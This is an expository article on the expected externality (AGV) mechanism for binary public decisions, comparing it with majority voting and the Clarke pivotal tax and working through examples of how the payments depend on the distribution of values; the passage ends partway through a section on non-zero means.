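# The expected externality mechanism for binary public decisions, and why it depends on the distribution of values

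## Choosing between two options when values are private

In the expected externality mechanism, members of a group report how much they value a project, and their reports determine whether the group adopts it and what members pay one another. Economists also call it the AGV mechanism, after Kenneth Arrow, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, who published it in 1979. It could be used by a town considering a new road, or by joint owners of a building who disagree about installing a lift. Some members gain from the project and others lose, and each knows only her own stake. The mechanism comes from mechanism design, the part of economic theory that studies which rules lead self-interested people with private information to a good collective result.

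### The model

A group of n people must adopt or reject one project. Person i's value vᵢ is the most she would pay to have the project adopted. If she opposes the project, vᵢ is negative, and its size is the most she would pay to stop it. She gets vᵢ if the group adopts the project and zero if it does not. In *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, Green and Laffont (1977) handle a costly project by subtracting the cost per head from everyone's value and then treating the project as free.

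Utility is linear in money. If person i receives a transfer tᵢ (negative when she pays), her utility is vᵢ + tᵢ if the project goes ahead and tᵢ if it does not. An extra dollar is therefore worth the same to her however much she has already gained or lost. This assumption is standard and fairly strong. Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023) also assume this in *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers*, and they consider their results more relevant to risk-neutral firms or shareholders than to risk-averse citizens of unequal wealth.

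The efficient decision is to adopt the project exactly when v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ is positive. When the sum is positive, the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off. When it is negative, the opponents could compensate the supporters for giving up the project. Efficiency in this sense depends only on the total, not on whether anyone is actually compensated.

The organiser, who runs the procedure, does not see anyone's value. She can only ask each person for a report rᵢ, which may differ from vᵢ, and apply a rule that everyone knows in advance.

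### What a majority vote leaves out

Suppose Ann values the project at 30, Bea at 20 and Cleo at −70. The total is −20, so the efficient decision is to reject the project, but a majority vote adopts it by two to one. Cleo would pay Ann 35 and Bea 25 to drop it, and all three would be better off than under the vote. *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent*, makes the same complaint, that the vote gives a passionate opponent and a lukewarm supporter equal weight although an exchange between them could benefit both.

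Goeree and Zhang (2016), in *One Man, One Bid*, compared the expected total value under majority rule with that under the efficient decision. They assumed an odd number of voters whose values are drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, so neither option is favoured beforehand. By their formulas, majority rule achieves all of the efficient total with one voter, about 87% with three and 82% with eleven, and the share falls towards √(2/π), or roughly 80%, as the electorate grows. The total loss grows without bound, even though the loss per person shrinks to zero.

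For any symmetric distribution, the limiting share is the average size of a value divided by the standard deviation. This ratio is also the correlation between a person's value and her vote, counted as +1 or −1. Each vote is an imperfect signal of the voter's value, and adding voters does not make it a better one. The share is lower when values vary more between mild and extreme than they do under a normal distribution. In laboratory elections with "moderate" and "extremist" voters, Goeree and Zhang observed losses of 22% in groups of three and 28% in groups of eleven, close to what the theory predicts.

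Majority rule does better when the organiser knows something about the values and adjusts the threshold. In another of Goeree and Zhang's examples, each voter has a 40% chance of favouring higher school spending, but supporters care three times as much as opponents. The right rule then keeps the status quo only if it wins at least 75% of the votes, and in a large electorate this rule almost always picks the efficient option. But the organiser needs the distribution of values to find the threshold, and if she knows it and the electorate is large, she might as well skip the vote and impose the option with the higher expected value. Voting is most needed when neither option has a higher expected value. In that case, if values are normally distributed, the share of the surplus lost by voting rises towards a fifth as the electorate grows.

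### Why asking people is not enough

Asking people for their values and adding up the answers does not solve this problem if people pay nothing for their reports. Ann's value is 30, but any report that raises the chance of adoption is good for her, so she does best to report an enormous figure. Cleo does best to report an enormous negative one. If the organiser caps reports at 100 in either direction, everyone reports either 100 or -100, and the procedure turns back into a majority vote.

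Charging people what they report produces the opposite distortion, because it gives them a reason to understate their values. If Cleo's value were −20 instead of −70, the project would be worth adopting, and Ann could report 1 and pay 1 instead of 30, with the project still adopted. Paul Samuelson thought in 1954 that this free-rider problem ruled out an efficient supply of public goods. According to *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2016), his verdict persuaded many economists that there was no point in looking for a solution.

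### The pivotal tax

The solution that emerged charges people for the effect of their reports on others. A report's externality is the change it causes in the total value that the other people get from the decision. A person is decisive, or pivotal, if her report changes which option wins. Under the pivotal tax, which Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, a decisive person pays the loss she causes the others, and nobody else pays anything. Tideman and Plassmann trace the idea back to William Vickrey's second-price auction of 1961, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which is the item's value to the person who would otherwise have had it.

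With honest reports, the three-person example comes out as follows.

| Person | Value | Total of the other two | Decision without her | Decision with her | Pivotal tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | −50 | reject | reject | 0 |
| Bea | 20 | −40 | reject | reject | 0 |
| Cleo | −70 | 50 | adopt | reject | 50 |

Without Cleo, Ann and Bea would adopt the project and gain a total of 50. Cleo's report blocks the project, so she pays the 50 they lose. She avoids a loss of 70, which leaves her 20 better off than if she had stayed silent.

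Cleo cannot do better by lying. If she reports −200, the decision and the tax stay the same. If she reports −40, the project passes, and she loses 70 to avoid a tax of 50. Exaggerating would not help her if she cared less, either. If her true value were −45, the project would pass under an honest report and she would lose 45, whereas reporting −60 would block it but make her pay a tax of 50.

Let R be the sum of the others' reports. If R is positive, the project goes ahead unless person i's report blocks it, in which case she pays R. She therefore chooses between payoffs of vᵢ and −R, and blocking is better exactly when vᵢ + R is negative. If R is negative, the project fails unless her report carries it, in which case she pays −R. Carrying it leaves her with vᵢ + R instead of zero, so it is better exactly when vᵢ + R is positive. In both cases, an honest report brings about the better choice.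 Her report affects whether she pays, but the amount depends only on the others' reports. Honesty is thus a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others report, so she needs no opinion about their values or truthfulness.

This protection covers individuals but not coalitions, as Green and Laffont noted. If Ann and Bea each report 100 and Cleo reports −70, the total is 130 and the project goes ahead. Neither Ann nor Bea is decisive, because the other's 100 is enough to outweigh Cleo's −70, so neither pays a tax.

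Payments can differ between papers because papers define a voter's payoff differently. The model above gives a voter either her value or zero, depending on the outcome. Goeree and Zhang, among others, give her plus the size of her value if her side wins and minus the same amount if it loses. This doubles the gap between the two outcomes and therefore every payment, so Cleo would pay 100. Shares of the surplus, such as the 80% for majority rule, do not change.

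### Why the tax money cannot simply go back

If Cleo's tax of 50 is split equally between Ann and Bea, who lost the project, each receives 25, and Ann has a reason to report 49 instead of 30. The total is then −1, so the group still rejects the project, but Cleo's tax rises to 69 and Ann's half rises to 34.50. *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026) explains, for auctions, that a rebate generally changes incentives because a participant may manipulate the revenue that comes back to her. Rebates that ignore the recipient's own report avoid this problem, but the rules that use them are designed only to come close to returning all the revenue.

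If the money cannot go back, it must leave the group, which the literature calls "money burning". *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (Nath and Sandholm, 2016) illustrates why this is awkward with a group of friends choosing a film, who would need an outsider to pocket their payments. Ideally, the mechanism would be budget balanced, meaning that transfers sum to zero for every set of reports.

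No tax achieves this in general. The explanation starts with a uniqueness result. *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Laffont and Green, 1977) showed that the rules that combine dominant-strategy honesty with the efficient decision are exactly the family introduced by Theodore Groves. Here, a Groves rule pays person i the sum of the others' reports if the project goes ahead, and in either case adds an amount hᵢ that may depend on the others' reports but not on her own. The pivotal tax is the Groves rule in which hᵢ is minus the total value the others would have got without her.

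Now take two people and ask the transfers to balance. When the project goes ahead they sum to r₁ + r₂ + h₁(r₂) + h₂(r₁), and otherwise to h₁(r₂) + h₂(r₁). Four pairs of reports are enough to produce a contradiction:

- both report 4, and the project goes ahead: 8 + h₁(4) + h₂(4) = 0
- both report −5: h₁(−5) + h₂(−5) = 0
- the first reports 4 and the second −5: h₁(−5) + h₂(4) = 0
- the first reports −5 and the second 4: h₁(4) + h₂(−5) = 0

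The first two lines require the four h terms to add up to −8, but the last two require them to add up to zero. A similar argument works for larger groups. In general, no mechanism can combine dominant-strategy honesty, the efficient decision and budget balance. Nath and Sandholm, like most of the literature, credit this result to Green and Laffont's work of the late 1970s.

The uniqueness result holds only "in general" because it needs values that can vary continuously. Holmstrom (1979) extended it to restricted sets of values, provided that they are "smoothly connected", and gave an example in which uniqueness may fail without that condition. A simple exception is a setting that Csóka (2026) uses for other purposes in *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism*. Each of three people values the project at either −6 or 10, so the total is positive exactly when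 at least two of them value it at 10. A plain majority vote is therefore always efficient, and honesty is dominant without any payments.

Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, proved the stronger negative result that, for a broad class of problems, any rule immune to manipulation misses the optimum "virtually everywhere" if burnt money counts as a loss. In the two-option model, the pivotal tax fails only when somebody is decisive, which is also when the group is closely divided. If Cleo's value were −10, for example, nobody would be decisive or pay, and the tax would deliver the efficient decision with nothing wasted.

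Nath and Sandholm show that if a rule involves no chance, treats the options alike, keeps honesty dominant and balances the budget, it must ignore at least one person's report when choosing between the options. If that person is Cleo, the group adopts a project it should reject. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, asks how much an organiser would have to know to avoid the impossibility, while also ensuring that nobody ends up worse off than under the status quo. To balance the budget exactly, she would need to know the precise surplus the group stands to gain, whenever there is one. If she only has to avoid a deficit, bounds on the surplus are enough. Either way, she needs facts about the particular group, which is much more than a general idea of how values vary.

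### The step taken in 1979

The solution was to replace dominance with a weaker requirement, an honest equilibrium (technically, a Bayes-Nash equilibrium in truthful reports). In such an equilibrium, honesty is each person's best reply on average over the values the others might have, provided the others are honest too. The pivotal tax makes honesty best for every possible R, whereas in an honest equilibrium a person may regret her honesty once she learns what the others reported, though she could not have expected to gain by lying.

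Unlike dominance, the weaker requirement assumes that each person holds probabilities about the others' values and expects them to tell the truth. But it lets the organiser pay a person for the average effect of her report instead of its actual effect, which makes it possible to balance the budget.

Arrow took this step independently of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet. In *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet study decentralised organisation, in which players delegate a choice to a "Central Agency" that must rely on what each player says about herself. They distinguish two ways of describing what a player knows about the others. Under "complete ignorance", honesty has to be a best reply for every combination of the others' characteristics, which they note is equivalent to dominance. The alternative gives each player explicit beliefs about the others, as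 in John Harsanyi's theory of games with incomplete information. They prove that if these beliefs are independent of the player's own characteristics, there are transfers that sum to zero and make honesty an equilibrium under the efficient decision. They wanted the transfers to balance because, when the decision is efficient and no money leaves the group, the players have no collective reason to reject the outcome. They had proved a related theorem for two players in a 1975 discussion paper on an "externality game".

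Arrow came to the problem from the debate over property rights. His chapter, "The Property Rights Doctrine and Demand Revelation under Incomplete Information", appeared in a volume in honour of the economist Tibor Scitovsky, and *The Coase Theorem*, in the Encyclopedia of Law & Economics, lists it among the writings on Ronald Coase's theorem. The theorem holds that without transaction costs the parties will bargain their way to an efficient outcome (Segal and Whinston 2016). Private values make such bargaining harder because a person who alone knows what a project is worth to her can gain by misstating it. "Demand revelation", the other subject in Arrow's title, was then the name for procedures like Clarke's, which Tideman and Tullock (1976) discuss in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*.

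The expected externality mechanism balances the budget, but the organiser needs more information than she does for the pivotal tax. She can calculate the pivotal tax from the participants' reports alone. To base payments on the average effect of each report on the other participants, she also needs a probability distribution of values. Eguia and colleagues stress that this distribution must match the participants' own expectations about how their reports will affect others.

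## How the expected externality payment makes honesty pay

The expected externality mechanism bases payments on average effects, so the organiser can calculate the payments before anyone has reported. Pratt and Zeckhauser call them "expected-externality payments" in *Incentive-based Decentralization*, a chapter in a book about Arrow's work.

### The procedure

1. The organiser announces the distribution of values that she will use. From it she computes a payment H(r) for every possible report r. H(r) is the total value that the other members can expect to get from the decision if one member reports r and the others report honestly.
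2. Members hand in their reports r₁, …, rₙ without seeing one another's.
3. The group adopts the project if the reports sum to more than zero, and otherwise rejects it.
4. The organiser pays each member i the amount H(rᵢ).
5. She recovers the money by charging each member an equal share of what the others receive.

In a group of three, Bea and Cleo each pay half of what Ann receives, Ann and Cleo each pay half of what Bea receives, and so on. Member i's net transfer is therefore

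tᵢ = H(rᵢ) − [the sum of H(rⱼ) over all other members j] / (n − 1).

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove that this formula works for any set of options, not only for two. If members' values follow different distributions, each member has her own function Hᵢ, and the argument stays the same.

The transfers balance because each payment H(rⱼ) appears once with a plus sign, in member j's own transfer, and n − 1 times with a minus sign and a weight of 1/(n − 1), in everyone else's:

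t₁ + … + tₙ = ΣH(rⱼ) − (n − 1) · ΣH(rⱼ) / (n − 1) = 0.

This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds whether or not the reports are honest, and it would hold for any other function in place of H.

Returning the money without distorting anyone's incentives is harder. Under the pivotal mechanism, Ann could raise Cleo's tax by exaggerating. Here, Cleo's payment depends only on Cleo's report and a distribution fixed in advance, so Ann's report can't change it. Ann's share of that payment is therefore fixed from her point of view, and she can ignore it when deciding what to report. Tideman and Plassmann likewise point out that if a tax depends only on the payer's own announcement, the organiser can give all the revenue to the other members without changing the payer's choice.

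### The proof of honesty

Take one member with value v who reports r, and suppose that the others report honestly. Let S be the sum of their values and g its probability density. The group adopts the project when S is greater than −r. The others then get S in total, and otherwise they get zero. H(r) is therefore the expectation of S over the cases where S exceeds −r:

H(r) = ∫ s g(s) ds, for s from −r upwards.

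The member gets v if the group adopts the project, plus her payment, minus her share of the others' payments. If C is the average size of that share, her expected utility is

(1) U(r) = v · Pr(S > −r) + H(r) − C.

Now suppose she raises her report by a tiny amount ε. The decision changes only if S lies within ε below −r, which has a probability of about g(−r)ε. In those cases the group adopts a project that it would otherwise have rejected, and the others get a total of about −r. The payment therefore changes at the rate

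(2) H′(r) = −r g(−r).

In the same cases the member herself gains v, so the first term of her utility rises at the rate v g(−r). C does not depend on her report. Altogether,

(3) U′(r) = v g(−r) − r g(−r) = (v − r) g(−r).

The quantity g(−r) is the tie density, the probability density of the others' reports summing to exactly −r, where a small change in her report decides the outcome. Because this density cannot be negative, moving her report closer to her value v from either side helps her or makes no difference. The honest report r = v is therefore her best reply overall, not just a point where the slope is zero. Where the tie density is zero, small changes in her report never affect the decision, so she is indifferent among them.

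Tideman and Plassmann interpret the payment as marginal cost pricing. Each extra dollar of value a person reports slightly raises her chance of getting her way, and its price is what the others lose when that dollar changes the decision. A person who reports honestly stops where that price equals her own benefit.

The proof above needs a density, but Csóka gives an argument that also covers the many examples with only a few possible values. Apart from the fixed charge C, the member's expected utility is the average of v + S over the cases in which the group adopts the project, counting every other case as zero, because her payment adds the others' average gain to her own. She therefore wants adoption exactly when v + S is positive. An honest report brings this about for every S, so no other report can do better. If a false report changes the decision in some cases, it lowers her expected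 utility by the average amount by which the group's total falls, counting cases where the decision stays the same as zero.

A Groves rule achieves the same alignment for each set of reports separately, because it uses the others' reported gain instead of an average. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's proof covers both rules. They consider rules that pay each member the others' total and then subtract an amount, and they show that honesty remains an equilibrium as long as a member's report cannot change the average amount subtracted from her payment. Under a Groves rule, her report cannot change the subtracted amount at all. Requiring only that her report not change the average gives the organiser enough freedom to balance the budget.

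It does not let her choose the average payment freely. Suppose that another rule also picks the efficient decision, and let T(r) be the average net transfer to a member who reports r. For honesty to be best at every value v, the slope v g(−r) + T′(r) must be zero at r = v, so T′(r) = −r g(−r). T(r) can therefore differ from H(r) only by a constant, although the rules may differ in how a member's transfer varies with what the others report. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove a corresponding result for choices that vary smoothly, such as the size of a park.

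### The payment as an average pivotal tax

By equation (2), H(r) rises with r below zero and falls above it, so the payment is largest for a report of zero. A member who reports zero leaves the decision to the others, who then adopt the project exactly when it benefits them in total. If she reports anything else, she sometimes overrules them. With a positive report r, she overrules them when S lies between −r and zero, and the others lose −S, which is her pivotal tax. Averaged over all cases, this tax equals H(0) − H(r).

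The organiser could therefore run the same mechanism by charging each member the average pivotal tax for that member's report and dividing that payment equally among the other members. H(0) is the same for everyone when all members' values follow the same distribution, so it cancels out of the net transfers.

These payments can still look odd to someone used to the pivotal tax. A member may pay even though her report did not change the decision, as a driver pays for insurance in a year without an accident. A decisive member may pay much less than the harm she caused.

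### Three people with values of −6 or 10

In Csóka's three-person example, each member's value is independently −6 or 10 with equal probability. From one member's point of view, the other two values are both −6, both 10, or one of each.

| The other two report | Chance | Their total | Decision if she reports −6 | Decision if she reports 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 and −6 | 1/4 | −12 | reject | reject |
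| −6 and 10 | 1/2 | 4 | reject | adopt |
| 10 and 10 | 1/4 | 20 | adopt | adopt |

If she reports −6, the others get 20 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, so H(−6) = 5. If she reports 10, they get 20 a quarter of the time and 4 half of the time, so H(10) = 7. Before anyone knows her report, the other two can expect 6. Csóka subtracts this from both figures, which leaves a payment of −1 for reporting −6 and +1 for reporting 10. Subtracting the same number from everybody's payment leaves the transfers unchanged and makes the payments easier to read as externalities. On average, an opponent's report makes the others worse off by 1, and a supporter's report makes them better off by 1.

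Each member receives her own payment minus half the sum of the other two members' payments. With two opponents and one supporter, for example, the supporter receives 1 − (−1 − 1)/2 = 2, and each opponent receives −1 − (−1 + 1)/2 = −1.

| Reports | Decision | Transfer to each opponent | Transfer to each supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6, −6, −6 | reject | 0 | none present |
| −6, −6, 10 | reject | −1 | 2 |
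| −6, 10, 10 | adopt | −2 | 1 |
| 10, 10, 10 | adopt | none present | 0 |

The three members' transfers sum to zero in every row, but they do not always go from winners to losers. When two supporters outvote an opponent, she loses 6 from the project and also pays 2. This 2 is her average pivotal tax, which she pays whether or not she blocks the project. Half of the time, an opponent blocks a project worth 4 to the other two members, so her average tax is 2. A supporter is never decisive here, so her average tax is zero.

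The next table shows what each member gets from an honest report and from a false one when the other two are honest. Each amount is her value from the decision plus her transfer.

| Member and report | Others −6, −6 (1/4) | Others −6, 10 (1/2) | Others 10, 10 (1/4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent reports −6 | 0 | −1 | −8 | −2.5 |
| Opponent reports 10 | 2 | −5 | −6 | −3.5 |
| Supporter reports 10 | 2 | 11 | 10 | 8.5 |
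| Supporter reports −6 | 0 | −1 | 8 | 1.5 |

If the opponent lied, her payment would rise by 2, but the project she dislikes would go ahead in an additional half of the cases, lowering her payoff by 3 on average. She would lose 1 overall. The group would also lose 1 on average, because the lie would change its total from zero to −2 half of the time. If a supporter lied, the group would forgo a total of 14 half of the time, an average loss of 7. Her own payoff would also fall by 7, from 8.5 to 1.5.

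Even without payments, the opponent would lose 3 by lying and the supporter would lose 5. With the payments, the opponent would lose 1 and the supporter 7, the same amounts the group as a whole would lose from each lie.

The opponent's two rows also show that honesty can be best on average without being best in every case. A lie would gain her 2 if the other two are both opponents (2 instead of 0) or both supporters (−6 instead of −8). She still reports honestly because a lie would leave her 4 worse off in the mixed case, which is twice as likely as either of the others. For a supporter, honesty is better in every column.

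Before the members learn their values, each expects (8.5 − 2.5)/2 = 3, and together they expect 9, which is all the value the project can generate. With the pivotal tax, two opponents facing one supporter would pay 4 each. This happens three times in eight, so the group would lose an average of 3 out of its 9. Even with full efficiency, an opponent who already knows her value would rather have no procedure. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, notes that budget balance of this kind is generally incompatible with voluntary participation.

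### Two people with values between −1 and 1

The second example has only two members, but their values can be anything between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely. For each member, S is simply the other's value, with a density of 1/2 throughout the range. The payment is

H(r) = ∫ s/2 ds, for s from −r to 1, which equals (1 − r²)/4.

With two members, each funds the other's entire payment, so the first member's net transfer is H(r₁) − H(r₂) = (r₂² − r₁²)/4. The member whose report is larger in absolute value therefore pays the other a quarter of the difference between the squared reports. Uniform values make this formula simple. Goeree and Zhang complain that the mechanism's payments generally depend on the reports and the distribution in a complicated way.

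Suppose the first member's value is 0.8 and the second's is −0.5. With honest reports the total is 0.3, and they adopt the project. The first member pays the second (0.64 − 0.25)/4 = 0.0975. She ends up with 0.7025 and he ends up with −0.4025, which still add up to 0.3. Under the pivotal tax, the first member would pay 0.5, because the second member would have rejected the project on his own. That money would leave the group, and the two together would be 0.2 worse off than if they had never considered the project. Averaged over all pairs of values, the efficient decision is worth 1/3 to the two members together, and the pivotal tax would take half of that, or 1/6.

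The first member might be tempted to report 1 to guarantee adoption. The table gives the parts of her expected utility that depend on her report. It leaves out what she pays for the other member's H, which averages 1/6 whatever she reports.

| Her report | Chance of adoption | Expected value from the project | Payment H(r) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.60 | 0.1875 | 0.7875 |
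| 0.8 | 90% | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

Reporting 1 instead of her true value of 0.8 raises her expected value from the project by 0.08 but reduces the payment she receives by 0.09, a net loss of 0.01. In this example, her expected loss from misstating her value is always a quarter of the square of the misstatement, so a report that is off by 0.1 loses her only 0.0025.

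The second member has much more reason to regret his report. Had he known that the first would report 0.8, he could have reported −0.81, blocked the project and paid about 0.004, instead of losing 0.4025. Under the pivotal tax, knowing this would not have helped him, because blocking the project would have cost him 0.8. Under the expected externality mechanism, he pays little for overruling a strong supporter because his payment depends on how likely he was to face one, not on whether he actually did. Members must therefore report without knowing what the others have reported.

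### What the proof of honesty assumes

Budget balance needs no assumption about what members know or want. The proof of honesty needs several, and each enters at a definite line.

- Risk neutrality enters at line (1), which adds average value to average money. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet build this into their model by defining a payoff as value plus transfer. In the three-person example, honesty exposes an opponent to a one-in-four chance of losing 8, whereas lying limits her loss to 6. If she dreads large losses enough, she will lie.

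- The honesty of the others also enters at line (1), where the project goes ahead if S exceeds −r. S is the sum of the others' values, but the decision depends on their reports, and the two are the same only if the others are honest. An opponent who expects the other two to report 10 whatever their values does better to report 10 herself, for −6 instead of −8.

- Secrecy enters at line (1) too, because the member averages over all the values that S might take. If she has seen the other reports, there is nothing left to average.

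- A distribution known to all enters at line (3), where the tie density appears twice. In v g(−r), it stands for the member's own belief about how likely she is to tip the decision. In r g(−r), it comes from the organiser's formula for H. The two terms cancel at r = v only if the member and the organiser agree about the density. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet assume that everyone's beliefs are common knowledge, so that nobody can knowingly disagree about what they are.

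- Independence enters at line (3) as well. The organiser uses one density g for every report, so the member must hold the same belief about S whatever her own value is. If a supporter takes her enthusiasm as a sign that others are enthusiastic too, her belief differs from an opponent's, and the same H cannot match both.

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet describe independence as "rather restrictive" when beliefs are also common knowledge. As they see it, independence means that a member learns nothing about the others' values from her own, and that she cannot distort the beliefs on which the payments rest by misreporting her value. They suggest the assumption could be justified if everyone knew that a random process with a given probability distribution had produced the members' values. Csóka's example fits that description, since each value is in effect the toss of a fair coin, but for a town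 deciding on a road, someone has to supply the distribution.

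## How the distribution of values sets the payments

The organiser uses the distribution only to compute H. Adding up the changes in equation (2) from zero to r gives the cost of reporting r instead of zero:

(4) c(r) = H(0) − H(r) = ∫ x g(−x) dx, for x from 0 to r.

Opponents face a positive cost too. For a positive number r, a report of −r costs the integral of x g(x) over the same range.

### The tie density as a price

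The integrand is the product of x and the tie density g(−x). The factor x is what the others lose if the decision changes at that point, and it is the same under any distribution. The distribution therefore affects the payments only through the tie density.

The charge for each extra dollar of report is proportional to the tie density. If ties became twice as likely, each extra dollar would be twice as likely to change the decision and would add twice as much to the payment.

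For a report of 3, equation (4) uses the density of the others' total only between −3 and zero, so the organiser does not need to know the rest of the distribution. How often that total comes to 40 or 60 matters only because more weight far from zero leaves less weight near it.

### What the pivotal tax does instead

The pivotal tax needs no density because the organiser calculates the externality from the reports. In the earlier example, one person has a value of 0.8 and the other has a value of −0.5. As the first person raises her report from zero, her pivotal tax stays at zero until the report reaches 0.5, where she becomes decisive. The tax then jumps to 0.5 and stays there however much higher she reports. Tideman and Plassmann point out that the tax at the jump always equals the smallest report that makes the person decisive.

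Equation (4) gives the average of this tax, because a jump at x has size x and is weighted by its density g(−x).

If the distribution changes but the reports do not, the expected externality payment changes and the pivotal tax stays the same. With values uniform between −1 and 1, the density is 1/2 and a report of 0.8 requires a payment of 0.16. If the organiser believed instead that values were uniform between −2 and 2, the density would be 1/4 and the same report would require a payment of 0.08. The pivotal tax would be 0.5 in both cases. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, lists this independence from the distribution among the attractions of the pivotal tax, although he considers the tax unworkable for other reasons.

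### Large groups with a mean of zero

In the two-person example, the cost is exactly r²/4 because the tie density is flat. In larger groups the density is not flat, but it becomes flatter over the range of possible reports as members are added. Suppose that values are still uniform between −1 and 1. With two other members, the density falls by half as a report rises from 0 to 1. With ten others it falls by about 13%, and with a hundred others by about 1.5%. The others' total spreads over a wider range as the group grows, while a single member's possible values stay the same, so what she pays depends only on a narrow part of the density curve near its peak.

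The central limit theorem turns this into a formula. Let each value have mean zero and standard deviation σ. The total S of n − 1 independent values then has mean zero and standard deviation σ√(n − 1), and in a large group it is approximately normal:

g(−x) ≈ exp(−x² / (2σ²(n − 1))) / (σ√(2π(n − 1))).

When x is small compared with σ√(n − 1), the exponential is close to one and the density is close to its peak, 1/(σ√(2π(n − 1))). Putting this constant into equation (4) gives

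(5) c(r) ≈ r² / (2σ√(2π(n − 1))).

(Strictly, the step from probabilities to densities needs a local version of the theorem, and values that vary smoothly enough for a density to exist.)

Goeree and Zhang derive the same limit from the probability of winning. They replace the normal cumulative distribution function with a straight line through its centre, which makes the density constant.

For 101 people with σ = 1, the others' total has a standard deviation of 10, and its density at zero, where the others are tied, is about 0.040. Reporting a value of 1 therefore costs about 0.02. The table compares the formula with the exact cost when values are normally distributed.

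| Report | Chance of being decisive | Others' average loss when she is decisive | Exact cost | Cost by equation (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.25 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 1 | 4.0% | 0.50 | 0.0199 | 0.0199 |
| 2 | 7.9% | 1.00 | 0.0790 | 0.0798 |
| 3 | 11.8% | 1.49 | 0.1755 | 0.1795 |

The second and third columns show why the payment grows with the square of the report. A member who reports 2 instead of 1 overrules the others about twice as often, because her report can reverse the decision over a range of totals twice as wide. She also does about twice as much harm when she overrules them, because they cared more in the additional cases. Her expected harm, and therefore her payment, is about four times as large. *Quadratic Vote Buying* (Weyl 2013) gives this explanation and compares the payment to the triangle that economists draw for the loss from a small tax. Doubling a small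 tax roughly doubles both the number of trades it prevents and the average loss on each, so the total loss roughly quadruples.

### What the organiser still needs to know

Equation (5) depends on the distribution only through its standard deviation, σ. The organiser also needs the size of the group, which she can count. A larger σ lowers the payment for a given report, because the others' total is more spread out and ties are rarer. If she puts σ at twice its true size, she charges half of what she should, which is a considerable error but one that grows only in proportion to her mistake.

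Goeree and Zhang had to do this calculation for their laboratory elections. A subject's value was 10 with a probability of three quarters and 70 otherwise, and she was equally likely to favour either option. Subjects bid from 0 to 10, and an honest bid was a tenth of the value, so 1 for a moderate and 7 for an extremist. On that scale, σ is √13, or about 3.6. *Electoral Design* (Goeree and Zhang, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, derives a payment of about 0.35b² points for a bid of b in a group of eleven. They rounded this to b²/3 to keep the instructions simple, so an honest moderate paid a third of a point and an honest extremist about 16 points.

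For groups of three, they doubled the price because a member of a smaller group is more likely to be decisive. The formula gives a slightly larger increase, by a factor of √5.

Values of this kind are far from normally distributed, but Goeree and Zhang calculated that with eleven honest voters, the chance of winning was very close to linear in a voter's bid over the whole permitted range. Averaging over the other ten voters removed most of the effect of the distribution's shape.

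The average of r² is σ², so by the formula each member of the group of 101 pays about 0.02 on average, and the group pays about 2 in total. The efficient decision is worth about 4 more to the group on average than rejecting the project outright. The payments therefore equal half of this gain, the same proportion as in the two-person example.

A member whose value is one standard deviation from zero pays on average as much as she receives. A member at two standard deviations pays a net 0.06, and one who is indifferent to the project receives a net 0.02. Goeree and Zhang compared each member's expected payoff with what she would get from a majority vote, assuming a large group and a symmetric distribution. For a member with value v, the advantage over voting is proportional to (|v| − σ)². Every member therefore does better than under voting, except one whose value is exactly one standard deviation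 from zero, who does equally well.

### Why papers give different constants

The coefficient of r² varies between papers, partly because they define payoffs differently and partly because n does not always refer to the same group of people. The last column gives the coefficient for 101 people with σ = 1.

| Source | What the decision gives a voter | What n counts | Coefficient of r² | Its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
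| Equation (5) | her value or zero | everyone | 1/(2σ√(2π(n − 1))) | 0.0199 |
| Weyl | her value or zero | everyone | 1/(2σ√(2πn)) | 0.0198 |
| Tideman and Plassmann | her value or zero | half of the electorate | 1/(4σ√(πn)) | 0.0198 |
| Goeree and Zhang | plus or minus the size of her value | half of the other voters | 1/(2σ√(πn)) | 0.0399 |

The first three agree, apart from whether they count 100 people or 101, a difference that disappears in large groups. Goeree and Zhang's coefficient is twice as large because their definition of payoffs doubles every payment. Weyl reconciles the two coefficients by noting that his value corresponds to twice theirs. Doubling the values multiplies r² by four and σ by two, so the cost doubles.

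Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, study a rule under which people buy votes and pay the square of the number they buy. When the mean value is zero, a person in a large group buys a number of votes roughly proportional to her value, and the square of the constant of proportionality printed in the paper is exactly the coefficient in equation (5). That constant fits payoffs equal to the value or zero. But the paper's payoffs are plus or minus the value, as in Goeree and Zhang, and with those payoffs its own condition for the best number of votes leads to twice the coefficient in equation (5).

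### What a non-zero mean does to the payments

If the average value is μ, the others' total is centred on (n − 1)μ instead of on zero. Its mean grows in proportion to the size of the group, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root. As the group gets larger, a tie therefore lies further and further out in the tail. Under the normal approximation, the tie density at zero is the earlier peak multiplied by

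exp(−(n − 1)μ² / (2σ²)).

If the same 101 people have values with σ = 1 but a mean of 0.5, the others' total averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so a tie requires it to fall five standard deviations below its mean. The exponent in the normal density is −12.5, which makes the density at zero about 270,000 times smaller than when the mean is zero. The next table covers means between these two cases, for normally distributed values.

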